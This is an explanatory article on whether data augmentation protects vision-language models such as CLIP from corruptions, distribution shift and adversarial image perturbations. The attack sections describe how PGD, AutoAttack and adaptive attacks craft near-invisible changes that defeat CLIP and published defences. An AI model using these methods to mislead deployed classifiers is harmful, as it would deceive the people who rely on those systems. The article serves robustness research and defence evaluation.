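# Data augmentation as a defence for vision-language models: what it protects against and where it fails

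## Vision-language models and three ways they fail

A vision-language model processes images and text together. People use these models to sort photographs by written description, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. The models make mistakes when images differ from those in their training data, and they fail far more often when somebody has altered an image to mislead them. A common remedy for image models in general is data augmentation, in which developers alter inputs, for example by cropping, blurring or adding noise. They then either train the model on the altered copies or compare its predictions on them when the model is in use. How much this helps a vision-language model depends on the kind of failure and on how the model gets from an image to an answer.

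### How CLIP matches images with text

Much of the research on robustness concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Researchers call these vectors embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that an image and its caption would have similar embeddings.

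Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, and for CLIP $N$ was 32,768. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$: the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Each batch yields $N \times N$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to mismatches. The image half of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

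$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$$

The image half of the loss is small when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The text half compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. The loss is contrastive because it scores each true pair against the wrong pairings. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues learned $T$ during training, starting at 0.07 and keeping it at or above 0.01.

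OpenAI trained these models with only one form of augmentation, a random square crop of the resized image. Photographs from the web already contain some blur and compression, but OpenAI added no noise, blur or adversarial perturbation to them.

To classify an image, the user writes one prompt per class, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding $t_i$. The image encoder turns the image $x$ into an embedding $f_x$. Write $s_i$ for the cosine similarity between $f_x$ and $t_i$. CLIP then gives class $i$ out of $k$ the probability

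$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T} + \dots + e^{s_k/T}}$$

and its answer is the class with the highest one. This function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities, is the softmax. Because the class names can come from a dataset on which nobody trained the model, the procedure goes by the name of zero-shot classification. It works well on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2%, as much as an older network, ResNet-50, that had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

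A made-up example shows how narrow the margins can be. Suppose a photograph shows a golden retriever on a lawn, and its cosine similarities with the classes golden retriever, Labrador and tennis ball are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a paper on defending CLIP while it is in use, gives 0.01 as the typical temperature. Dividing the similarities by 0.01 gives scores of 27, 25 and 22. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so we can subtract 27 from each before taking exponentials: $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, which add up to 1.142. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. If a change to the image lowers the first similarity by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, CLIP labels the dog a Labrador with a probability of 87.6%. The temperature does not affect which class wins, because it never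 changes the order of the scores, but it gives the wrong answer as high a probability as the right one had.

### Models that answer in text

A large vision-language model (LVLM), such as LLaVA, can describe a picture or answer a question about it in sentences. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) describes LLaVA as a frozen CLIP image encoder joined to a language model such as Vicuna. "Frozen" means that the encoder's weights do not change while the combined model is trained. A small trained layer converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model receives for words.

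The language model receives the picture only as the encoder's output. If an alteration moves the output for a dog close to the output for a bus, the language model receives roughly what it would for a bus. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can look for such an alteration without using the language model. The system's structure doesn't show how much of the encoder's error the language model can correct, but it can apparently correct some. Tu and colleagues compared LLaVA with CLIP on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult images from an image generator, where each model had to choose among four classes. LLaVA did better than CLIP on the ambiguous categories, and its lead was larger with Vicuna as its language model than with Mistral. Nobody had computed those images to mislead the encoder, so the result is only weak evidence about recovery from an attack.

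### One photograph, three failures

Take the golden retriever again, and assume that CLIP labels the original photograph correctly.

A corruption is an image distortion that nobody introduced to fool the model. Examples include motion blur from a shaking hand, sensor noise in poor light, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

A pencil drawing of the same dog still shows a golden retriever, but no simple filter turns the photograph into that drawing. The difference between such drawings and the photographs a classifier usually learns from is a natural distribution shift. The shift can also be less visible, as with photographs of dogs from another source, taken with different cameras and against different backgrounds.

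Finally, an attacker can change each pixel value in the original photograph by a tiny amount, computed from the model itself so that "Labrador" or "tennis ball" scores highest. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a person comparing the two pictures side by side would usually not notice it.

The size of the change is a poor guide to the kind of failure, since motion blur alters the photograph far more than the attacker does. What separates a corruption from an attack is how the change comes about. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with right answers $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is

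$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\Pr\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

the share of right answers averaged over corruptions as they happen to occur. Adversarial robustness asks for more: an image counts only if the answer stays right under every perturbation $\delta$ of the allowed size,

$$\Pr\left(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A model can do well on the average and badly on the worst case. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that neural networks can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

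### Test sets for corruption and distribution shift

The usual test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of distortion, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The distortions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, such as defocus, frost and pixelation. The summary score, mean corruption error, compares a model with AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each type of distortion, it divides the model's total error over the five severities by AlexNet's, and it then averages these ratios as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A second version of the score first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so that it measures only how much worse the model gets on corrupted ones. By that measure, later networks had hardly improved on AlexNet.

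Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles distortions absent from its training data. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that the list omits occlusions, translations and rotations.

Four datasets recur in studies of natural distribution shift. ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. Its makers followed ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, but *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy still dropped significantly. ImageNet-R ("Rendition") holds paintings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-Sketch holds drawings. Despite its name, ImageNet-A ("Adversarial") contains ordinary, unaltered photographs, which its makers picked because an existing classifier got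 them wrong.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP on all four in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and of a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels. ViT-B/32 is a small vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet |
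|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.40 | 78.73 |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.73 | 71.16 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.29 | 44.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.42 | 32.55 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.35 | 33.64 |

CLIP loses about 21 points of accuracy on sketches and 32 on ImageNet-A. Its gain on ImageNet-R is partly an artefact, because that set uses only 200 of the 1,000 classes and so leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. However, the ImageNet-trained network was tested on the same 200 classes and still lost 34 points. Researchers often use a measure called effective robustness to correct for the two networks' different starting accuracies on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues found CLIP models less robust than their ImageNet-trained counterparts.

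### Attacks and what they measure

An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so every test of adversarial robustness fixes an attack budget, $\epsilon$. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4.

The most common way of spending the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the right answer less likely. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$,

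$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y)\right)\right)$$

where Proj does the pulling back and, for CLIP, $L$ can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the right class. The procedure needs full access to the model, a condition that researchers call white-box. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

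Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the share on the same images after a stated attack. Su and Balogh measured both for CLIP ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, using an attack of ten PGD steps of 1/255 each with a budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy averaged 62.57% and robust accuracy averaged 0.11%. Robust accuracy was 0.00% on seven of the datasets, including pets, flowers and food, and never exceeded 0.59%. A modest attack therefore removes almost all of the undefended model's accuracy, whereas blur and sketches remove only part of it.

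The budget could have been far smaller. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. With the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, the median for CLIP ViT-B/32 was about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only with the name of the attack, because almost any model looks robust against a weak one. In the same tests, at a budget of 8/255, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0% against the basic iterative method and 10.2% against an attack that takes a single gradient step. It scored 41.0% when the attacker could only query the model and observe its outputs, and 62.8% when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a substitute model.

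Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as "Labrador" for the golden retriever. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular answer, such as "tennis ball". The distinction makes little difference for undefended CLIP. On six datasets, Su and Balogh measured an average robust accuracy of 0.03% under untargeted PGD and 0.21% under a targeted version.

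PGD can be too weak. When a classifier gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this on one supposedly robust model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Dividing the model's scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but let PGD find many more errors. They also blamed PGD's fixed step size. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two improved versions of PGD with different losses, a method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack almost always gave a lower robust accuracy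 than the original papers, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%.

Attacks on a defended model can be non-adaptive or adaptive. Suppose a system blurs each image slightly before passing it to CLIP. A non-adaptive attack computes its perturbation against CLIP alone, and the blur may remove some of it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, here by also computing the gradient through the blur, so that the perturbation survives. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences and got round all of them, though the inventors of nearly all had run adaptive evaluations of their own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence, and researchers must still design the adaptive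 attack by hand.

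## What augmentation is and why it might protect a model

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training examples, called views, each paired with an answer that the developer takes to be right. For example, a developer can blur some training images to prepare the model for blurred photographs, or attack the model during training and train it on the resulting images to prepare it for attacks. Alterations differ in what they change and in how they are chosen. The method of choosing matters more for robustness because it determines what training minimises.

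### What developers alter

The oldest alterations are geometric changes, such as cropping, flipping and rotating, and colour changes, such as raising the brightness or lowering the contrast. The developer sets a range of values, and the software picks one at random for each image.

Other methods mix images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended two training images pixel by pixel and blended their labels in the same proportion:

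$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here each label $y$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the right class. With $\lambda = 0.6$, mixing a photo of a golden retriever with one of a cat gives a double exposure labelled "0.6 golden retriever, 0.4 cat". The software draws a new $\lambda$ each time from a Beta distribution. The settings that worked best on ImageNet mostly produce values near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates.

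Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that such blends look unnatural and confuse a network about where the object is. Their method cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills it with the same region of another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where image A stays and 0 inside the rectangle, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each image's share of the label equals its share of the area. For $\lambda = 0.75$, the rectangle has half the image's width and half its height, so image B gets a quarter of the label.

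*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) mixes several versions of one image, so the label stays the same. It runs the original through three chains of one to three random operations each, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends that average with the original in a random proportion. A single long chain would also give variety, but it soon makes the picture unrecognisable, which the blending prevents. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness to keep ImageNet-C's corruptions out of the training.

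A developer can also use another model to produce new images. Stylized-ImageNet, for instance, uses style transfer to change the textures in photographs while keeping the objects. An image generator can create a new scene from a caption, but the developer then has to trust that the image matches the caption.

Augmentation for vision-language models can alter the text as well as the image. A language model can rewrite "a golden retriever on a lawn" as "a large yellow dog on the grass", which is still true but omits the breed. Some changes must be made to the image and caption together. If the software mirrors a picture captioned "a dog to the left of a bench", it must also change "left" to "right".

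Mixing is awkward for captions because two sentences can't be averaged the way two labels can. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* that Mixup and CutMix destroy small details needed to match images with text. They instead add random noise to the vectors that the image encoder first produces from the patches of an image. In a pilot study, this scored 80.89% on a dataset of bird species, against 79.33% for noise added to the pixels. The pilot tested ordinary classification, so it supports the claim about image-text matching only indirectly.

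Unlike all the alterations described so far, a worst-case perturbation depends on the model being trained, because an attack such as PGD computes it from the model's gradients. The training software therefore has to compute a new perturbation once the weights have changed.

### Three training objectives

Without augmentation, training minimises the average loss over a fixed set of examples. A large network can do this by memorising them, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and its behaviour between and around the examples is then anybody's guess. With random alterations, training minimises

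$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x_i), y_i)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the distribution from which the software draws an alteration $t$, and $L$ for the loss. Nobody computes the expectation exactly. The software draws one alteration each time an image comes up, and over many passes the draws approximate the average. For Mixup and CutMix the label changes along with the image. A rare alteration that the model gets badly wrong adds little to this average.

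The original CLIP was trained with very little augmentation, only a random crop of each image. Radford and colleagues explain that with 400 million image-text pairs, they had little reason to worry about overfitting, where a model fits its training data but does poorly on other data. CLIP's predecessor ConVIRT, which was trained on medical images, also picked one sentence at random from the text accompanying each image. They dropped this step because many of CLIP's captions had only one sentence. Any tolerance the original CLIP has for noise, blur or attack must therefore come from something other than augmentation.

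A consistency penalty asks for something else, namely that the model give the same prediction for every view. AugMix adds such a penalty to the ordinary loss. Write $p_0$ for the probabilities that the model gives for the original image, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for those it gives for two altered copies. The loss is

$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2} \text{KL}(p_k \,\|\, m)$$

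Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, $m$ is the mean of the three predictions, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction lies from that mean. If a model with two classes gives "golden retriever" 90% on the original and 80% and 40% on the copies, the mean is 70%, the three divergences are about 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and the penalty is 0.111. The penalty is zero whenever the three predictions agree, even if all three give "golden retriever" only 10%. Only the first term of the loss uses the correct label, and only for the original image. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with two copies worked better than comparing it with one.

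A consistency penalty needs no labels for the altered copies, so methods that adjust a model or its inputs while the model is in use can rely on a similar idea.

Adversarial training replaces the average over alterations with a maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

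The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. If the loss were small even at the maximum, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a deep network in practice, so PGD approximates it. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that a network trained against PGD should also resist other attacks that use gradients, but PGD could still have missed an isolated, worse perturbation. Training against PGD also usually takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

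*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes a robust training method by the data it starts from, the changes it allows to those data, and the rule for choosing among those changes. Mixup alters the starting data and allows no further changes, while adversarial training keeps the original data and uses the worst allowed change. A developer can therefore combine the two by applying adversarial training to mixup's data. In the paper's experiments on images and on models of human preference, well-chosen combinations often did better than the best single method, but the best choice varied with the task and the measure of success.

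### The argument in four premises

The case for augmentation as a defence rests on four premises:

1. The alteration leaves the right answer unchanged.
2. The failures that occur in use resemble the alterations practised in training.
3. Practice on sampled alterations protects against chosen ones.
4. Robustness gained on one task carries over to others.

Every use of augmentation needs premise 1 in some form. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard assumption as being that copies made from an example belong to the same class. Mixup and CutMix change the label along with the image, so they assume instead that a blend of two images should have the same blend of labels. In adversarial training, the attack budget keeps the original label correct, since a change of 4/255 to each pixel value won't make a golden retriever look like a Labrador to a human viewer.

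Protection against corruptions requires premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 depends on how the augmented images look, so excluding certain operations doesn't settle whether it holds. AugMix excludes blur, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, note that it can overlay shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur. Protection against natural distribution shift requires the same two premises. Simple filters don't satisfy premise 2 in that case, but style transfer and image generators come closer.

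If the developer has trained only on random alterations, protection against deliberate attacks depends on premise 3. Training on worst-case perturbations removes that dependence but requires a narrower version of premise 2, that the attacks the model faces in use match those in training in both type and perturbation budget. For example, training against tiny changes to every pixel does not cover a sticker placed over part of the picture.

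Premise 4 applies whenever people use a model for a task other than the one used in its robust training. This is normal for vision-language models. For example, a developer might fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet's classes, and then one user might sort satellite images with it while another connects it to a language model.

Even gains in plain accuracy don't always carry over to a model built on the augmented network. Yun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Mixup and gained 1.1 points of accuracy, but an object detector built on that network scored 1.7 points lower than one built on the ordinary network. CutMix raised accuracy by 2.3 points and the detector's score by 1.1. These results are on unaltered images, so they don't measure robustness directly, but they are a reason not to take premise 4 for granted.

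### Random noise against a chosen perturbation

A simple linear model shows why premise 3 is doubtful. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has $d = 150{,}528$ inputs. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each input by a weight of either $+w$ or $-w$, adds up the products, and outputs "golden retriever" if the total is above zero.

First add random noise that raises or lowers each input by $\epsilon$ on the toss of a coin. Each input then moves the score by $+\epsilon w$ or $-\epsilon w$, and most of these movements cancel. The average change is zero. Its variance is the sum of $d$ variances of $\epsilon^2w^2$, so the typical change is the square root of that sum:

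$$\epsilon w \sqrt{d} \approx 388\,\epsilon w$$

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Now nothing cancels, and the score falls by

$$\epsilon w d = 150{,}528\,\epsilon w$$

which is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388, times as much. No pixel value has changed by more than it did under the random noise.

Suppose $w$ is 0.001, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the score for a photograph of the dog is 0.3. The attacker needs an $\epsilon$ of 0.002, or about half of 1/255, to bring the score down to zero. Random noise would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.77, or about 197/255, to move the score by 0.3 in a typical draw.

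The argument that many tiny changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper also argues that noise with an average of zero barely changes the score, so a noisy example is hardly more difficult than the original and the model learns little from it. The paper tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, by attacking networks with a single gradient step at $\epsilon = 0.25$. A network trained without noise or attacks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. The error was 86.2% after training with random changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and 90.4% after training with noise spread evenly between those limits. Training on the attack itself reduced it to 17.9%. That last figure overstates the protection, because the test used the same weak attack as the training, but the noise clearly gave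 little protection. MNIST images also have only 784 pixels, so the corresponding factor is 28, not 388.

Mixup gave a similar result on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues reported that it lowered a ResNet-101's error under a single-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%. Under a ten-step attack with full access to the network, the error was 99.6% with Mixup and 99.9% without it.

Random noise isn't useless in principle. For a linear model with squared error, Hanselle and colleagues show that training on Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as adding $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This favours small weights, and small weights give an attacker less to work with. The difficulty is how much noise it takes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the exact relation for a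 linear model. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies is misclassified, the nearest misclassified image lies at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the summed squared changes. For an error rate of 1% this comes to $2.33\sigma$.

In the example above, an attack that changes all 150,528 values by 4/255 moves the image a distance of about 6.1. A linear classifier that withstands this attack must therefore classify at least 99% of noisy copies correctly when the noise has a standard deviation of 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A person would see little but static in those copies, so training on them would violate premise 1 to make premise 3 hold.

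### What the linear example leaves out

The factor of 388 is an upper limit even for linear models, reached only when all the weights are the same size. If only 1% of the inputs had any weight, it would drop to about 39. The random noise in the example is also independent between pixels. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, so their effect on the score can be much larger or smaller than calculated.

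In a deep network, the effect of a pixel on the score depends on the other pixels, so the best direction for an attack changes as the image changes. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient at every step. Papers have disagreed about how far this undermines the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which assumes that a network is close to linear around an input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described that explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and rejected it, finding that the network was significantly less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions.

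Premise 3, however, depends more on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for any classifier whose boundary curves little enough, including linear ones, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest successful one. They report that this estimate fits deep networks very accurately. By their theorem for linear classifiers, an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation just ten times as long as the shortest, so a mostly random perturbation can still be dangerous.

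Ford and colleagues reached a compatible result by experiment. For networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, they compared the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most test images, the relationship was close to what a flat boundary would predict. Both sets of findings may be right, since a network's output can bend many times along a line while the boundary stays nearly flat at the scale of an attack.

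The linear example also treats the weights as fixed, but training changes them. A linear model cannot be constant around each training image and still tell the classes apart. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can represent such a function, though ordinary training does not push it to learn one. Training on noise could therefore, in principle, help a deep network more than a linear one. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest error further away on average, but that it improved robustness to noise more, and that adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. Premise 3 therefore seems to hold weakly for these networks, in that training on sampled noise gives some protection against chosen perturbations, but much less than training on the chosen perturbations themselves.

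All of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP's decision boundary lies where an image is equally similar to two prompts, and it moves when the user changes the prompts. A boundary that is nearly flat between "golden retriever" and "tennis ball" may be curved between "golden retriever" and "Labrador", and no single measurement covers every list of classes a user might supply.

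## Alterations that change the right answer

Researchers call an alteration label-preserving if it satisfies premise 1, that is, if the right answer stays the same. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, state the condition with a function $f^*$ that gives the true answer for every image. Write $T_\alpha$ for the alteration and $\alpha$ for its settings, such as the size of a crop. The alteration preserves the label of image $x$ if

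$$f^*(T_\alpha(x)) = f^*(x)$$

for every $\alpha$ that the software can draw. If the condition fails, they prove, a model that fits all its altered training examples perfectly must disagree with $f^*$ somewhere.

An ordinary classifier answers only one question, namely which class an image belongs to. People ask a vision-language model many different questions about the same image, so the condition has to include the question $q$:

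$$f^*(T_\alpha(x), q) = f^*(x, q)$$

### One photograph, six questions

An example photograph of a park has a golden retriever on the left, a bed of red tulips filling the right, a sign between them that reads PARK, and two small dogs at the right-hand edge. The table shows the correct answers after software mirrors the photograph, shifts its hues, or crops it closely around the retriever.

| Question | Original | Mirrored | Hues shifted | Cropped |
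|---|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is in front? | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| What flowers are these? | tulips | tulips | tulips | none visible |
| What colour are they? | red | red | purple | none visible |
| Which side is the retriever on? | left | right | left | middle |
| What does the sign say? | PARK | mirrored letters | PARK | no sign visible |
| How many dogs are there? | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Mirroring the photograph leaves four of the six answers unchanged, shifting its hues leaves five, and cropping it leaves only one. These counts depend on the photograph and on how strong the alteration is. Without the sign, mirroring would change only the answer about left and right, and a slight hue shift would leave the tulips red.

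### Invariance and equivariance

A model $f$ is invariant to an alteration $T$ if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes by a fixed rule $T'$:

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(T(x)) = T'(f(x))$$

When an image is mirrored, the right answer to a question about sides changes from "left" to "right", or the reverse. Invariance is the special case in which altering the image leaves the right answer unchanged.

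Training on altered copies with the original answers pushes a model towards giving the same answer before and after the alteration, even when the right answer changes. Suppose the question is which side of a photograph a dog is on, and dogs appear equally often on both sides. Software mirrors half the training photographs but keeps the old answers. Of the training images that now show a dog on the left, half have the answer "left" and half have the answer "right", so the model can only guess on a new photograph. Swapping "left" and "right" in the answers to the mirrored photographs would solve this problem. No such rule can correct a count of dogs after cropping, because the new count depends on where the dogs stood, so somebody has to look at the picture again.

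Alterations can make a caption wrong more easily than an ImageNet label, because a caption can include several details and one wrong detail makes it false. *UniCLIP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "a red apple is on the right of sliced green apples". Mirroring reverses the sides, greyscale removes the colours, and a crop can cut off some of the fruit, yet the label "apple" would still be correct after all three. Training with CLIP's contrastive loss would raise the similarity between the altered picture and the false caption. If another caption in the batch described the altered picture correctly, training would lower the similarity between them. Even the random crop that OpenAI used can remove an object that the caption mentions.

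### What training on rotated images removes

Researchers could measure the harm from unwanted invariance before CLIP existed. Contrastive learning on images alone resembles CLIP's training, but it pairs two altered copies of the same photograph instead of an image and its caption. The model is trained to give those copies similar embeddings and to give copies of different photographs dissimilar ones.

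In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) used MoCo, a method of this kind, to train a ResNet-50 on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained one version with random rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees and one without. They then froze each network and trained two linear classifiers on its output, one to name the object and one to tell which way up the photograph was. The table gives both accuracies in per cent.

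| Training | Rotation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Guessing would score 25% on rotation, so MoCo lost about half of its lead over chance. Rotating both views by the same angle hardly helped.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC). The network's output feeds several embedding spaces. One is invariant to every alteration, and each of the others is sensitive to a single alteration. In the rotation space, two views of a photograph match only if they have the same rotation, so the shared network has to keep information about rotation.

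When MoCo trained on the same full set of alterations, LooC had only a modest advantage on iNaturalist, a dataset of about 1,000 species, scoring 41.7% to MoCo's 39.5%. On ImageNet-C's corruptions for the 100 classes, MoCo scored higher, with 47.4% to LooC's 45.4%.

The choice of alteration also affected robustness. LooC with rotation was more accurate than the original MoCo on photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints (34.2% against 29.2%), but less accurate on the corrupted images (42.7% against 48.2%). These networks were trained on images without captions, so the results don't establish how large the effect is in CLIP.

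### Classes that lose while the average rises

An alteration can also preserve the answer for some classes but not others. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops, and varied the minimum share of the image that a crop could keep, from 100% down to 8%. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The damage carried over when they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify species in another dataset, iNaturalist. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

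Balestriero and colleagues ran six pretrained networks on crops of different sizes to test when cropping makes an image's label wrong. On average, the label seemed to stay correct until less than 30% of the image remained. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise at about 50%. A single crop setting therefore gives some classes many more usable training images than others.

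That can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also harmed particular classes, and it penalises large weights without altering any image. In a statistical test at the 95% level, random cropping failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of ImageNet's classes on ResNet-50, and weight decay for 30.3%. For cropping, the share was only 1.0% on a vision transformer and 0.1% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Training can also damage an ability without changing the relevant right answers. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models were less accurate than standard CLIP on photographs with misleading printed text.

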